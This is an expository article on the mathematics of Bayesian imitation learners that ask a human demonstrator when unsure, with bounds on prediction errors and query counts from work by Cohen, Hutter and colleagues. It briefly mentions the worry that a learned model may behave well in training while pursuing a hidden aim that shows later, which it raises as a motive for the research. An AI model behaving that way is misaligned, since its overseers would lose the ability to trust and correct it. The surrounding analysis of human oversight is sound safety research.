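# How many times must a Bayesian imitator ask its human? Query bounds and the prior weight of the human's policy

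## What is an imitator that asks when unsure, and what is the prior weight of a human policy?

In imitation learning, a machine learning system (the imitator) learns to act by copying another agent (the demonstrator), usually a person. A Bayesian imitator starts with a list of hypotheses about how the demonstrator behaves, gives each one a probability, and revises those probabilities as it observes the demonstrator's actions. When the hypotheses that remain plausible disagree about what the demonstrator would do next, some Bayesian imitators ask the demonstrator to decide, then learn from that decision. Much of the theory of such imitators comes from the computer scientists Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter and their co-authors, who have published on it since 2019. It concerns how closely an imitator can match a person's behavior while asking that person less and less.

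Imitators are of interest in AI safety because a machine that does only what a trusted person would do should be about as safe as that person. It could still be very useful, since it might run faster than a human thinks and in many copies. *Just Imitate Humans?*, a forum post from 2019, suggested gathering the data by putting a group of people in a house with a computer, showing them images, videos and other files, and recording what they type in response. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine and reject six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction. But the case for safety depends on how well the machine imitates, and one that has only begun to learn imitates poorly and can do damage that later improvement won't repair.

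### The setting

At each time step, somebody picks an action from a finite set and the environment returns an observation. The history records all actions and observations so far, and who picked each action. A policy gives the probability of each action after each possible history. It can be random and depend on the whole history, so people who get tired, change their minds or toss a coin still have a policy. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) assumes only that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a known list, which may be infinite as long as its entries can be numbered. It assumes nothing about the environment, which may also be random and change over time.

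The environment never resets. Earlier formal work on imitation dealt with repeated episodes of fixed length, with a fresh start after each one. A driving program with only one car can't start afresh after a crash. Practice in a simulator helps if the simulator is accurate enough. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a sales representative who emails possible clients. Nobody can restart a relationship with a real client, and no simulation could anticipate what all the clients will need.

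Trial and error is a bad way to learn under these conditions. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate this with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner cannot tell in advance which is which. Because its first choice is permanent, the learner does better if it can ask someone who knows.

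A query is a time step at which the human demonstrator picks the action instead of the imitator. The human's choice is carried out and is also evidence about the human's policy. When the imitator acts alone, it gains no such evidence because it observes only its own choice.

In Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's method, the imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible policy gives it, and queries the human with the remaining probability, θ. Suppose two policies remain plausible. Under one, the human accepts an offer with probability 0.7 and declines with probability 0.3. Under the other, both probabilities are 0.5. The lowest values are 0.5 for accepting and 0.3 for declining, so the imitator accepts 50% of the time, declines 30% of the time and queries the remaining 20%. If either policy is the true one, the imitator never takes an action on its own more often than the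 human would have.

An imitator that queried at every step would match the human perfectly but save the human no work. A theorem about fidelity therefore means little without a limit on queries, as Cohen and colleagues remark. Plaut and colleagues likewise require both that their learner's performance approach that of the person it asks and that the share of steps on which it asks fall towards zero. The absolute number of queries matters too. Someone who answers one query a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, answers 120,000 in a year and would need more than eight years to answer a million.

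### Where the idea came from

The human who steps in first appeared in the design of a reinforcement learner, a system that learns to collect reward. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes this learner, named BoMAI, which works in episodes in a sealed room with a human operator. Another human, the mentor, sometimes takes over for a whole episode, and the probability of this rises with the amount of information BoMAI expects to gain from the episode. BoMAI has a list of possible mentor policies with a probability for each, which the later imitator also uses. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), by the same three researchers, develops the design further. BoMAI is not an imitator, because it consults the mentor to learn how to earn reward and, when the mentor is not in control, picks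 the actions it predicts will earn the most.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda removed the reward and had the agent imitate the human. Cohen announced their paper in February 2021 in a forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published it in 2022. The post's title refers to the worry that a learned model may behave well during training while pursuing another aim that shows only later. To address this, the post proposes that the imitator ask for help whenever plausible models disagree about the probabilities of the human's actions.

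### Prior weight and description length

Before seeing any data, the imitator gives every policy on its list a positive probability, and these probabilities sum to one. The probability it gives the true human policy is the prior weight, w. After each query, the imitator uses Bayes' rule to update the weights of all the policies to posterior weights. It multiplies each policy's weight by the probability that policy assigned to the human's answer, then rescales the weights to sum to one. If a policy assigned the answer probability zero, its weight becomes zero and stays there.

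Equal weights are a natural choice for a short list, but an infinite list cannot have them because equal positive weights would add up to infinity. Cohen and colleagues mention the option of listing all computer programs that compute a policy and giving each a weight proportional to 2^(-length), where length is the number of bits in the program.

The formula comes from coin tossing. Write each policy as a string of zeros and ones, in a code where no string forms the beginning of another. Now toss a fair coin repeatedly, writing 0 for heads and 1 for tails. The chance that the tosses begin with one particular string of b bits is one half multiplied by itself b times, which is 2^(-b). At most one string in the code can match the tosses, so the chances for all the strings add up to one at most, and they can serve as probabilities. Mathematicians call this limit on the sum the Kraft inequality.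 As *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) explains, the correspondence also runs the other way: any set of probabilities yields a code, with lengths that match up to rounding. The description length of the human policy is the number of bits b that specify it in the code, and so

w = 2^(-b), or equivalently b = log2(1/w).

(If the weights add up to less than one, rescaling multiplies all of them by a common factor, which this formula leaves out.)

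The condition that no string begins another is necessary. Without it, the two one-bit strings, with weight 1/2 each, would already use up the whole probability, and the strings of each greater length would add another 1. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) gives a standard fix, which encodes a string of L bits in L + 2 log2(L) + 1 bits. For a program of a million bits, this adds about 41 bits, which is negligible relative to the program's length but divides its weight by about two trillion.

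Each additional bit in a policy's program halves the policy's prior weight. A 10-bit policy has a weight of one in 1,024, a 20-bit policy about one in a million, and a 100-bit policy about one in 10^30. A program that behaves like a particular person would need far more than 100 bits, possibly billions.

Such a prior favours simple policies, and *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* calls the resulting distribution "a rigorous form of Occam's razor". But how simple a policy is depends on the programming language. If the human policy takes 50 more bits in one language than in another, its prior weight is about 10^15 times smaller in the first. Cohen and colleagues see no clear standard for choosing the language and do not claim to have solved the philosophical problem of where priors should come from.

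### Eight policies

For example, a clerk pays every refund claim up to a fixed limit and refuses every claim above it. The imitator knows this but doesn't know the limit, which may be any multiple of £10 from £10 to £80. The eight possible policies can be labelled with three bits each, from 000 to 111, and since all the labels have the same length, none is the beginning of another. Each policy has a prior weight of 1/8. The policies are deterministic, meaning that after any history, each gives one action probability one. The imitator treats a policy as plausible until an answer contradicts it, so by the rule of lowest probabilities it acts when all the surviving policies agree and queries when any two differ.

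The clerk's real limit is £50. Six claims arrive in turn.

| Claim | Limits still possible | What these policies predict | Who decides | Limits eliminated | Weight of the true policy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £5 | £10 to £80 | all pay | imitator pays | none | 1/8 |
| £45 | £10 to £80 | £10 to £40 refuse, £50 to £80 pay | clerk pays | £10, £20, £30, £40 | 1/4 |
| £30 | £50 to £80 | all pay | imitator pays | none | 1/4 |
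| £75 | £50 to £80 | £50 to £70 refuse, £80 pays | clerk refuses | £80 | 1/3 |
| £55 | £50, £60, £70 | £50 refuses, £60 and £70 pay | clerk refuses | £60, £70 | 1 |
| £65 | £50 | refuses | imitator refuses | none | 1 |

After three queries one policy is left, and the imitator never asks again. Asking prevented a mistake on the £55 claim. Two of the three policies then remaining, with two thirds of the weight between them, predicted payment, so an imitator that followed the majority would have paid a claim that the clerk refuses.

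The number of queries depends on the order of the claims as well as the number of policies. If the claims for £55 and £45 had come first, two answers would have been enough. Claims for £15, £25, £35, £45, £75, £65 and £55, in that order, would have taken seven, because each answer eliminates only one policy. No order can require more than seven, because every query eliminates at least one of the seven wrong policies. The imitator can also stop asking before it has identified the clerk's limit. If every claim after the second had been for less than £50, the four surviving policies would have agreed each time, and the imitator would have worked alone from then on without knowing which of them was true.

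The example assumes that the clerk's real policy is one of the eight and has positive prior weight. This assumption is called realizability. Suppose instead that the clerk refuses all claims on Fridays, and that none of the three queries fell on a Friday. The imitator would still end up fully confident in the £50 limit, and it would pay claims on Fridays without asking. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda assume realizability throughout, but they concede that it is not feasible in many real contexts, because a computational model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person.

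A longer list makes the assumption easier to accept. If the list holds all programs, the assumption is only that some program behaves exactly as the human does. The 2021 announcement adds that the imitator can be larger than the person it models, so it avoids the puzzles that arise when a system has to model a world containing itself. But a longer list also requires more computation. Even if the list holds only programs that run in linear time, which makes the imitator computable in principle, no real machine could keep track of them all. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) call the imitator intractable and say they lack the tools to test a proposal built on it experimentally.

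Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested an imitator on a short list of policies, with a demonstrator who behaves randomly. The demonstrator is a travel agency employee who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients by answering four yes-or-no questions for each request, such as whether the place should have a Michelin star. For each client and question, the employee says yes with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. These twelve unknown probabilities give 3^12 = 531,441 possible policies, so under equal weights the true one would have a description length of about 19 bits. Over 20 runs of 32,768 time steps, the imitator made 487 queries on average, or one for about every 25 requests, and no client left the agency. The number of queries is far above 19 partly because a random demonstrator's answer seldom rules a policy out and usually only makes some policies a little less likely than others. The imitator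 was also set to keep considering a policy until its share of the weight fell to about one part in a hundred trillion.

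## Prediction error grows only with the number of bits. Does the number of queries?

At the travel agency, the imitator made 487 queries on average to learn a policy of about 19 bits. Prediction alone is much easier. Suppose a Bayesian learner predicts each of the human's decisions and then always sees what the human did. If the true policy is on its list, the learner's total expected error over all time is at most about 0.69 per bit, or 13 for the employee's 19 bits. Ray Solomonoff published this result in 1978, and it holds for infinite lists and in any environment. If an imitator likewise needed only one query per bit, one person could teach it a policy of a million bits in a little over eight years of daily answers.

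### A majority vote errs at most once per bit

In the simplest version, every policy is deterministic and starts with its prior weight. Before each decision, the learner adds up the weights of the remaining policies that predict each action and predicts the action with the largest total. It then sees the human's action and removes every policy that predicted a different one.

When the prediction is wrong, the policies that predicted the human's real action hold at most half of the surviving weight, because those behind the predicted action hold at least as much. Each mistake therefore removes at least half of the surviving weight. The weights sum to one at the start, so after m mistakes at most 2^(-m) is left. The true policy always survives, and its weight w is part of what is left. So w ≤ 2^(-m), which means that

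m ≤ log2(1/w) = b.

When there are two possible actions and all policies have equal weight, *Binomial Weighting* calls this method the Halving algorithm. In the earlier example with eight possible refund limits, a majority vote makes at most three mistakes in predicting the clerk, regardless of the number or order of claims. With a million equally weighted policies, it makes at most about 20.

### The error in predicting a random human

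People are not deterministic, and even a learner that knew the human's policy exactly could not foresee a coin toss. Error then has to mean the distance between the learner's probabilities and the true ones. The learner's probabilities come from the Bayes mixture, which is the average of all the policies' predictions, weighted by their posterior weights. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the true policy gives action a the probability p(a) and the mixture gives it m(a), the divergence is

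d = the sum over all actions of p(a) × ln(p(a)/m(a)).

It is zero when the two agree on every action and positive otherwise. It is infinite if the mixture gives probability zero to an action the human might take.

The human in the earlier example accepts an offer with probability 0.7. If the only other policy on the list accepts with probability 0.5, and the two policies have equal weights, the mixture starts at 0.6 for accepting and 0.4 for declining. Its error at the first step is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.4), or about 0.022.

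Hutter's *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* derives the limit on the total in a few lines. Let p(x) be the probability the true policy gives to a whole sequence x of n decisions, and m(x) the probability the mixture gives it.

1. Before any data arrive, m(x) is the sum of every policy's probability for x, each multiplied by that policy's prior weight. One term of the sum is w × p(x), and no term is negative. So m(x) ≥ w × p(x), and ln(p(x)/m(x)) ≤ ln(1/w) for every possible sequence.
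2. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its successive decisions, each given the past. This is true of the mixture too, because Bayes' rule updates the weights in just the way that makes it true. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so ln(p(x)/m(x)) is the sum over all n steps of ln(p/m) for the decision the human took.
3. Given the past, the expected value of each term in that sum is the KL divergence at that step.

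The expected total of the divergences over n steps is therefore the expected value of ln(p(x)/m(x)), and

expected total error ≤ ln(1/w) = b × ln 2 ≈ 0.69 b.

Since n does not appear on the right-hand side, the bound holds for all time. The environment's probabilities cancel because they appear in both p(x) and m(x).

By Bayes' rule, p(x)/m(x) is also the true policy's posterior weight divided by its prior weight. The total error is therefore the expected rise in the logarithm of the policy's weight, and that weight can't exceed one. In the example with two policies, the weight starts at 1/2 and approaches one as decisions accumulate, so the total error approaches ln 2, or about 0.69.

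For a policy of 20 bits, the total prediction error is at most 13.9. Hutter shows that the expected number of steps at which the mixture's probability for an action is off by more than ε is therefore at most ln(1/w)/ε², which is 1,386 for 20 bits and an ε of 0.1. But these errors can come late. If two policies agree for ten years and then differ, the learner will make its errors about them in the eleventh year.

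Hutter also covers learners that use the mixture to choose actions, each with a loss between 0 and 1. If someone who knows the true policy would have a total expected loss of L, the learner's is higher by at most 2D + 2√(L × D), where D is the total error just derived. If L is zero, as it can be with a deterministic human, the excess is at most 1.39 per bit. If L is 10,000 and the policy has 20 bits, the excess can reach about 772. So when the human is random, the number of bits limits the total divergence but not the number of extra wrong guesses.

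### Trusting the single most probable policy

The averaging matters a great deal. Suppose the learner instead follows the surviving policy with the largest weight. If all policies are deterministic, each mistake removes the policy the learner followed, but perhaps no other. The learner can follow a wrong policy over the true one only if the wrong policy's prior weight is at least w. At most 1/w policies can have that much weight, and one of them is the true policy, so the learner makes at most 1/w − 1 mistakes, which is 1,048,575 mistakes with 20 bits.

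The number of mistakes can be that large. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, give an example with N policies of equal weight. Under the true policy the human always answers yes. Each of the others switches permanently from yes to no at a different step, from step 1 to step N − 1. The surviving policies remain equally probable, so if the learner always happens to pick the one that is about to switch, it is wrong N − 1 times in a row. A majority vote makes at most one mistake here, because only one surviving policy answers no at each of these steps.

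For random policies, Poland and Hutter prove that the total expected squared error of the single most probable policy is at most 21/w. They use squared error because a single policy may give probability zero to something the human then does, which makes the KL divergence infinite. They call the 21/w bound exponentially worse than the mixture's and show that no general bound can be much better, even if every policy on the list is a coin with a fixed bias. In the coin example, the error is small at each step but lasts a very long time, which they consider tolerable in practice. They worry more about the policies that switch, where the error stays large for about 1/w steps.

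| How the learner predicts | Human | What the bound limits | Bound | With 20 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted majority vote | deterministic | mistakes | log2(1/w) | 20 |
| Most probable policy | deterministic | mistakes | 1/w − 1 | 1,048,575 |
| Bayes mixture | random | expected total KL divergence | ln(1/w) | 13.9 |
| Most probable policy | random | expected total squared error | 21/w | about 22 million |

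Poland and Hutter add that much of machine learning resembles the single-policy method. Training a neural network with a complexity penalty, and then predicting with that network alone, is in effect searching for the most probable hypothesis.

### Why a limit on errors is not a limit on queries

An imitator would need few queries if it could ask only when it was about to be wrong, but it can't identify those steps. The error at each step depends on the true policy, and *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) points out that nobody can compute it without knowing that policy. A cautious imitator therefore has to ask whenever it might be wrong, so most of its queries come at steps where it would have been right.

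In the clerk example, when the claims come in the order that takes the imitator seven queries, a majority vote gets the first six right, because only one surviving policy differs from the rest each time. The vote ties on the seventh, so the seven queries prevent at most one mistake. On longer lists of this kind, a cautious imitator can need about 1/w queries.

The other difficulty is that the imitator sees the human's action only when it asks. The proof for the majority vote assumes that every mistake removes half of the surviving weight, but a mistake does this only if the learner finds out about it. In the earlier table of six claims, only the limits £50, £60 and £70 were still possible when the £55 claim arrived, so an imitator that followed the majority without asking would have paid it. It would not have learned that the clerk refuses such claims, so it would have paid every later £55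 claim too. The bound of three mistakes would no longer hold, and the number of mistakes could grow forever.

For the imitator of Cohen and colleagues, the three steps of the proof still work if they count only the queried steps. A step with query probability θ then contributes θ × d to the expected total instead of d, and the result is

expected total of θ × d ≤ ln(1/w).

The classic argument gives an imitator only this inequality. An imitator that never asks satisfies it, because when θ is zero, d can be arbitrarily large at every step, and so the imitator may be wrong forever. The inequality also allows θ to be one at every step when d is always zero, which means an imitator can keep asking even though it would always have been right. To limit queries, the rule for asking has to tie θ to a quantity whose total is finite.

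Even a learner that sees every outcome can need to admit ignorance many times. In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh introduced a framework for learners that must either predict accurately or answer "I don't know". Lattimore and colleagues apply Bayesian prediction to this framework, using K equally weighted hypotheses. Their learner keeps the hypotheses that the data have not made too improbable, and it predicts only if each of them differs from the mixture by at most ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, every prediction is within ε of the truth, and the learner answers "I don't know" at most (K/ε) × ln(K/δ) times, up to a constant factor.

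With 20 bits, K is about a million. If ε and δ are both 0.01, the formula gives about 1.9 billion refusals, leaving out the constant. Lattimore and colleagues measure the mixture's error by the squared Hellinger distance, which adds up the squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities. With 99% probability, these distances total at most 23 over all time, so the error exceeds 0.01 on at most about 2,300 steps. The learner needs so many more refusals because it doesn't know which steps those are. Lattimore and colleagues note that the worst case occurs only when a single hypothesis differs from the mixture at each step, as in the clerk's seven claims.

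### BoMAI asks when it expects to learn

BoMAI, the reward-seeking agent of 2019, was the first attempt by Cohen, Hutter and their co-authors to prove that a learner of this generality needs its human less and less. Its rule for asking uses a quantity that it can calculate without knowing the truth and that does run out. Before each episode, BoMAI works out its expected information gain, meaning how far it expects its posterior weights to move if the mentor takes over for that episode. The measure is again the KL divergence, this time from the new weights to the old ones. The weights cover both the mentor's policy and the world, meaning the rules that produce observations and rewards. BoMAI then hands over the episode with probability

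θ = min(1, η × expected information gain),

where η is a positive constant that the designers choose.

The clerk example illustrates the rule if each claim is an episode, η is 1 and the imitator has nothing to learn about the world. All eight policies pay a £5 claim, so the expected gain is zero and the imitator does not ask. On a £45 claim the policies split four against four, so the answer would rule out half of them. The expected gain is ln 2, and θ is 0.69. On a £15 claim only one policy differs from the rest, and θ falls to 0.38. The cautious imitator would ask about that claim with certainty.

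The proof that θ tends to zero has four steps. Its main idea, as Cohen and colleagues put it in the 2019 paper, is that the agent starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount of information to gain.

1. By the rule, θ is at most η × gain. Multiplying both sides by θ gives θ² ≤ η × θ × gain.
2. The product θ × gain is the part of the episode's expected information gain that comes from the chance of a handover. BoMAI may also learn about the world in episodes that it controls itself, and expected gains are never negative. So θ × gain is at most the whole expected gain of the episode.
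3. Now suppose that the true world and mentor are drawn at random with BoMAI's own prior weights, which is what BoMAI expects. In each episode the logarithm of the true pair's weight changes by some amount, and the expected change is the information gain. Over all episodes these changes add up to the logarithm of the final weight minus that of the first. The final weight is at most one, so for a pair of prior weight v the total is at most ln(1/v). Averaging over all pairs gives the sum of v × ln(1/v), which is called the entropy of the prior. Under BoMAI's own expectations, then, the sum of θ² is at most η × entropy.
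4. BoMAI's expectation is an average over all pairs of world and mentor, and the true pair's share of the average is the product of its two prior weights. No term is negative, so the true pair's term alone can't exceed η × entropy. Dividing by its share gives

expected sum of θ² ≤ η × entropy / (w of the mentor × w of the world).

The constant η appears only once because step 1 replaces only one of the two factors of θ². The theorem states only that the sum is finite, and the explicit bound comes from the last line of its proof.

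Step 4 makes the bound exponential in the number of bits again. Suppose the mentor and the world take 20 bits each and all pairs have equal weight. The entropy is only 27.7 nats, but the two prior weights multiply to 2^(-40), so the bound is about 30 trillion times η. Describing the whole environment may well take more bits than describing the mentor, in which case the world's prior weight increases the bound more than the mentor's does. An imitator avoids the world's factor because it only has to predict the human.

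The proof also requires a prior with finite entropy, and some natural priors don't have one. An earlier example encoded a string of L bits in L + 2 log2(L) + 1 bits. If every string describes a different policy, the policies of each length L share a weight of 1/(2L²). Their codes are each at least L bits long, so together they add at least 1/(2L) bits to the entropy, and the sum of 1/(2L) over all lengths is infinite. Using 3 log2(L) instead of 2 log2(L) makes the entropy finite. For a program of a million bits, this adds 20 bits to the code, which divides the prior weight by another million.

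If the weights are equal, we can avoid the division in step 4. Lattimore and colleagues study the same total information gain for a learner that predicts a sequence. They use the same division to prove a general bound of entropy/w, but for K hypotheses of equal weight they prove a much smaller bound, 6 ln²K + 14 ln K + 8. They also give an example in which the total exceeds ½ ln²K − 1. BoMAI's episodes also form a sequence, drawn from one of K distributions if there are K pairs of world and mentor, so the smaller bound applies. Together with steps 1 and 2, it limits the expected sum of θ² to η × (6 ln²K + 14 ln K + 8). With 20 bits each for the mentor and the world, this is about 5,000 times η instead of 30 trillion times η. It grows with the square of the number of bits rather than exponentially. But an infinite list can't have equal weights, so this doesn't help with a prior over all programs.

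### Few queries can mean many mistakes

Asking fewer queries helps only if the learner still acts well. Suppose an imitator uses BoMAI's rule with η = 1 and has a million policies of equal weight, all but one of which pay a certain kind of claim. The expected gain from asking about such a claim is 0.000014, so the imitator would handle about 70,000 of them on average before its first query, and its policy weights would not change until then. If the clerk's true policy is the one that doesn't pay, the imitator would get all of those claims wrong. The rule leads to so few queries because the true policy has so little weight, and the resulting number of mistakes is close to what an exponential bound would allow.

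Cohen and colleagues' results about BoMAI's performance are asymptotic. Its predictions about episodes led by the mentor approach the truth, and its expected reward per episode eventually falls no more than a vanishing amount below the mentor's. They remark that the agent can't determine how large its prediction error may be for a given expected information gain. A small expected gain therefore doesn't show that BoMAI can safely act alone at that moment.

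### A finite sum of squares allows endless queries

The expected number of queries is the sum of θ, which can be infinite even when the sum of θ² is finite. If θ is 1/i in episode i, the squares add up to 1.64, but the expected number of queries grows without limit, though slowly, reaching only about 14 after a million episodes. If θ is i^(-0.6) instead, the squares add up to about 5.6, and the expected number of queries is about 630 after a million episodes and about 158,000 after a trillion. BoMAI's theorem is consistent with both cases.

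The theorem does imply that the share of queried episodes falls to zero. If S is the bound on the expected sum of squares, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the expected number of queries in the first n episodes is at most √(n × S), so the expected share is at most √(S/n). This guarantees a share of at most 1% only once n reaches 10,000 × S. In the example with 20 bits each for mentor and world and an η of 1, that is 50 million episodes with the smaller bound and 3 × 10^17 with the one in the BoMAI proof. Each query also requires the mentor to act for a whole episode, not just one action.

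In the 2021 version, Cohen and colleagues say the result "essentially" means that θ falls faster than 1/√i. This is accurate if θ falls steadily, but θ need not do so. Suppose that θ is zero except in episodes 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and that it is 1/k in episode 2^k. The squares have a finite sum, yet in episode 1,048,576 the query probability is still 5%, about 50 times 1/√i. A long period without queries therefore doesn't show that the mentor is no longer needed. Cohen and colleagues still suggest dismissing the mentor once people are satisfied with BoMAI's performance, and they acknowledge that this gives up any guarantee of further improvement.

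### Two agents from 2020

Two later designs drop BoMAI's fixed episodes. One is Mentee, which Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) present in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They prove, under an assumption about the environment, that any agent certain to learn to act optimally will, with probability one, eventually either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself, because it has to try everything. Mentee therefore leaves exploration to a mentor. It considers handing over control for periods of various lengths, and the more information it expects from a period, the more likely it is to hand over control. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers goes to zero.

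In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) base the decision to ask on reward rather than information. Their agent takes the most probable models of the world until these hold a fixed share of the posterior weight, such as 95%. It then finds the plan with the highest worst-case reward across those models. To decide whether to ask, it samples one model of the world and one of the mentor from the posterior and calculates how much reward that mentor would earn in that world. It asks the mentor to act if this reward exceeds its own plan's worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case reward is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the query probability tends to zero and that, in the limit, the agent does at least as well as the mentor.

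A limit of zero is a weaker guarantee than a finite sum of squares. A query probability of 1/ln(t) at step t tends to zero, but after a billion steps it is still almost 5%, and by then the mentor has answered about 50 million queries. Neither result gives a finite bound on the number of queries or on the sum of any power of their probabilities. The later imitator's caution is based on the pessimistic agent's idea of considering the worst case over the most probable models. The imitator applies this idea to models of the human, and its theorem bounds the sum of the cubes of its query probabilities.

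## What does the main theorem on queries prove?

Cohen and colleagues prove their bound for an imitator that goes through four operations at each time step.

1. It ranks the policies by posterior weight, largest first.
2. It divides each policy's weight by the combined weight of that policy and all policies ranked above it. If the ratio is at least α, a threshold between 0 and 1 that the designers choose, the policy belongs to the top set.
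3. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any policy in the top set gives that action.
4. It queries the human with the remaining probability, θ.

The first-ranked policy has a ratio of 1, so the top set always has at least one member. Further down the ranking, the weights shrink and the combined weight grows, so the ratios fall. The nth policy's weight is at most the average of the first n, so its ratio is at most 1/n. The top set therefore holds at most 1/α policies, even if the list is infinite. A smaller α lets in more policies, which makes the imitator more cautious and more likely to ask.

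### One step with three policies

Suppose the imitator has to accept or decline an offer, α is 0.2, and the list holds three policies.

| Policy | Weight | Combined weight down to this rank | Ratio | Probability of accepting | Probability of declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

C's ratio is below 0.2, so only A and B are in the top set. The lowest probabilities they give are 0.6 for accepting and 0.1 for declining, so the imitator accepts 60% of the time, declines 10% and queries the remaining 30%. If α were 0.05, C would also be in the top set, and the imitator would query 70% of the time.

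An answer can make the imitator more likely to ask. If the human declines, Bayes' rule changes the weights to 0.23 for A, 0.46 for B and 0.31 for C. All three ratios now exceed 0.2, so θ rises to 0.7 at the next offer of the same kind. If the human accepts, the weights become 0.73, 0.24 and 0.03, and θ stays at 0.3.

If B is the true policy, the human alone would accept 60% of offers. With the imitator in place, the probability of acceptance at this step is 78%, because the imitator accepts 60% itself and the human accepts 60% of the 30% that the imitator hands over. This is 1.3 times the human's probability, and 1.3 is 1 + θ. The ratio can't exceed 1 + θ while the true policy is in the top set, because the probability that the imitator itself accepts never exceeds the human's probability, and the queries add at most θ times the human's probability.

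With an α as large as 0.2, the true policy can easily drop out. If the human accepts the first two offers that the imitator hands over (a 36% chance), B's ratio falls to 0.18. Only A remains in the top set, so the imitator never asks again and accepts 90% of offers from then on. Cohen and colleagues recommend an α far below w, because the probability that the true policy ever drops out is at most α/w.

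### A limit on the sum of cubes

The main theorem on queries states that

expected sum of θ³ over all time ≤ s, where s = |A| × (1/α³) × (24/w + 12)

and |A| is the number of actions. It holds for every α, in every environment and for every human policy on the list.

If the weights in the table are prior weights and B is the true policy, s is 2 × 125 × 92, or 23,000. For a 20-bit policy with two actions and α equal to w/100, s is about 6 × 10^31.

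Like the theorem about BoMAI, this one permits infinitely many queries, as Cohen and colleagues say. Its limit on the sum of cubes is also weaker in form than a limit on the sum of squares. If the query probability θ is 1/√i at step i, the squares have an infinite sum but the cubes add up to only about 2.6. The expected number of queries is then about 2,000 after a million steps and two million after a trillion.

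The imitator can keep querying forever, even with only two policies. In one example, they have equal prior weights and α is 0.01. Under the true policy, the human accepts each offer with probability 1/2. Under the other, the probability at step i is 1/2 + 1/(4√i). While both policies are in the top set, the query probability θ equals the difference between these two probabilities. An answer at step i provides about 2θ² units of evidence against the wrong policy, measured by KL divergence, but the imitator gets an answer only with probability θ. The total expected evidence is therefore about twice the sum of θ³ over all steps, which is less than 0.1. The wrong policy would leave the top set only if the evidence against it reached about 4.6. With probability above 98%, both policies stay in the top set forever. In that case the imitator never stops querying, and makes about 500 queries in the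 first million steps and 500,000 in the first trillion.

In this example the cubes add up to 0.04, while s is 120 million, so the theorem's bound is about three billion times the actual sum. The theorem is still right not to guarantee a finite number of queries.

The imitator can ask forever only if its policies disagree by smaller and smaller amounts. When all policies are deterministic, as in the clerk example, θ is always zero or one, so θ³ equals θ and the expected number of queries is at most s. More generally, if every nonzero θ is at least some g > 0, then θ is at most θ³/g², and the expected number of queries is at most s/g². If the probabilities in the table of three policies are the same at every offer, the smallest nonzero θ is 0.3, and the expected total is at most about 256,000 queries.

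### At most t^(2/3) × s^(1/3) queries in t steps

When θ can be arbitrarily small, the theorem still limits the number of queries in any fixed period. The cube of an average is never larger than the average of the cubes. Applied to the query probabilities in the first t steps, this gives

(expected queries / t)³ ≤ (expected sum of θ³) / t ≤ s/t.

Taking the cube root and multiplying by t yields

expected queries in the first t steps ≤ t^(2/3) × s^(1/3).

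If s is 23,000, the limit is 284,000 queries in the first million steps and 28 million in the first billion. The share of queried steps falls to zero, but cutting it to a tenth takes a thousand times as many steps. A share of at most 1% is certain only after s × 1 million steps.

Before step s, the limit is larger than the number of steps, so an imitator that asked at every step would satisfy it. For the 20-bit policy, the theorem therefore doesn't constrain the number of queries in the first 6 × 10^31 steps.

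The power of t can hardly be improved for this imitator. In the example with two policies, if the difference starts small enough and shrinks as i^(-0.34), its cubes still have a small finite sum. Both policies then probably stay in the top set, and the number of queries grows as t^0.66. Powers closer to 2/3 are possible in the same way. A much better bound for this rule would need a smaller s.

### How the proof arrives at s

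Most of the proof is about a learner that sees every decision the human makes. The proof bounds how wrong the policies in the top set can be, and the imitator appears only in the last step.

1. Define a policy's score as its prior weight multiplied by the probability it gives to the data so far. Ranking by score is the same as ranking by posterior weight. For a fixed number n, let R(x) be the sum of the n highest scores after data x. If p(x) is the true probability of x, the true policy's score is w × p(x), so R(x) ≥ w × p(x).

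2. For the Bayes mixture, which adds up all the scores, the totals after each possible next decision sum to the total before it. The values of R can sum to more, because different policies may lead after different decisions. In the table of three policies, with n = 1, R starts at 0.6. It becomes 0.54 if the human accepts, when A leads, and 0.12 if the human declines, when B leads. The two add up to 0.66, an excess of 10%.

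3. The expected total of these relative excesses is at most 1/w. The expectation multiplies each excess by p(x), and the excess is itself a fraction of R(x). By step 1, p(x)/R(x) is at most 1/w, so the expected total is at most 1/w times the sum of the absolute excesses over all sequences. In that sum the intermediate terms cancel, which leaves the sum of R over all sequences of the final length minus its starting value. Since R never exceeds the Bayes mixture, whose values sum to one, the result is at most 1/w.

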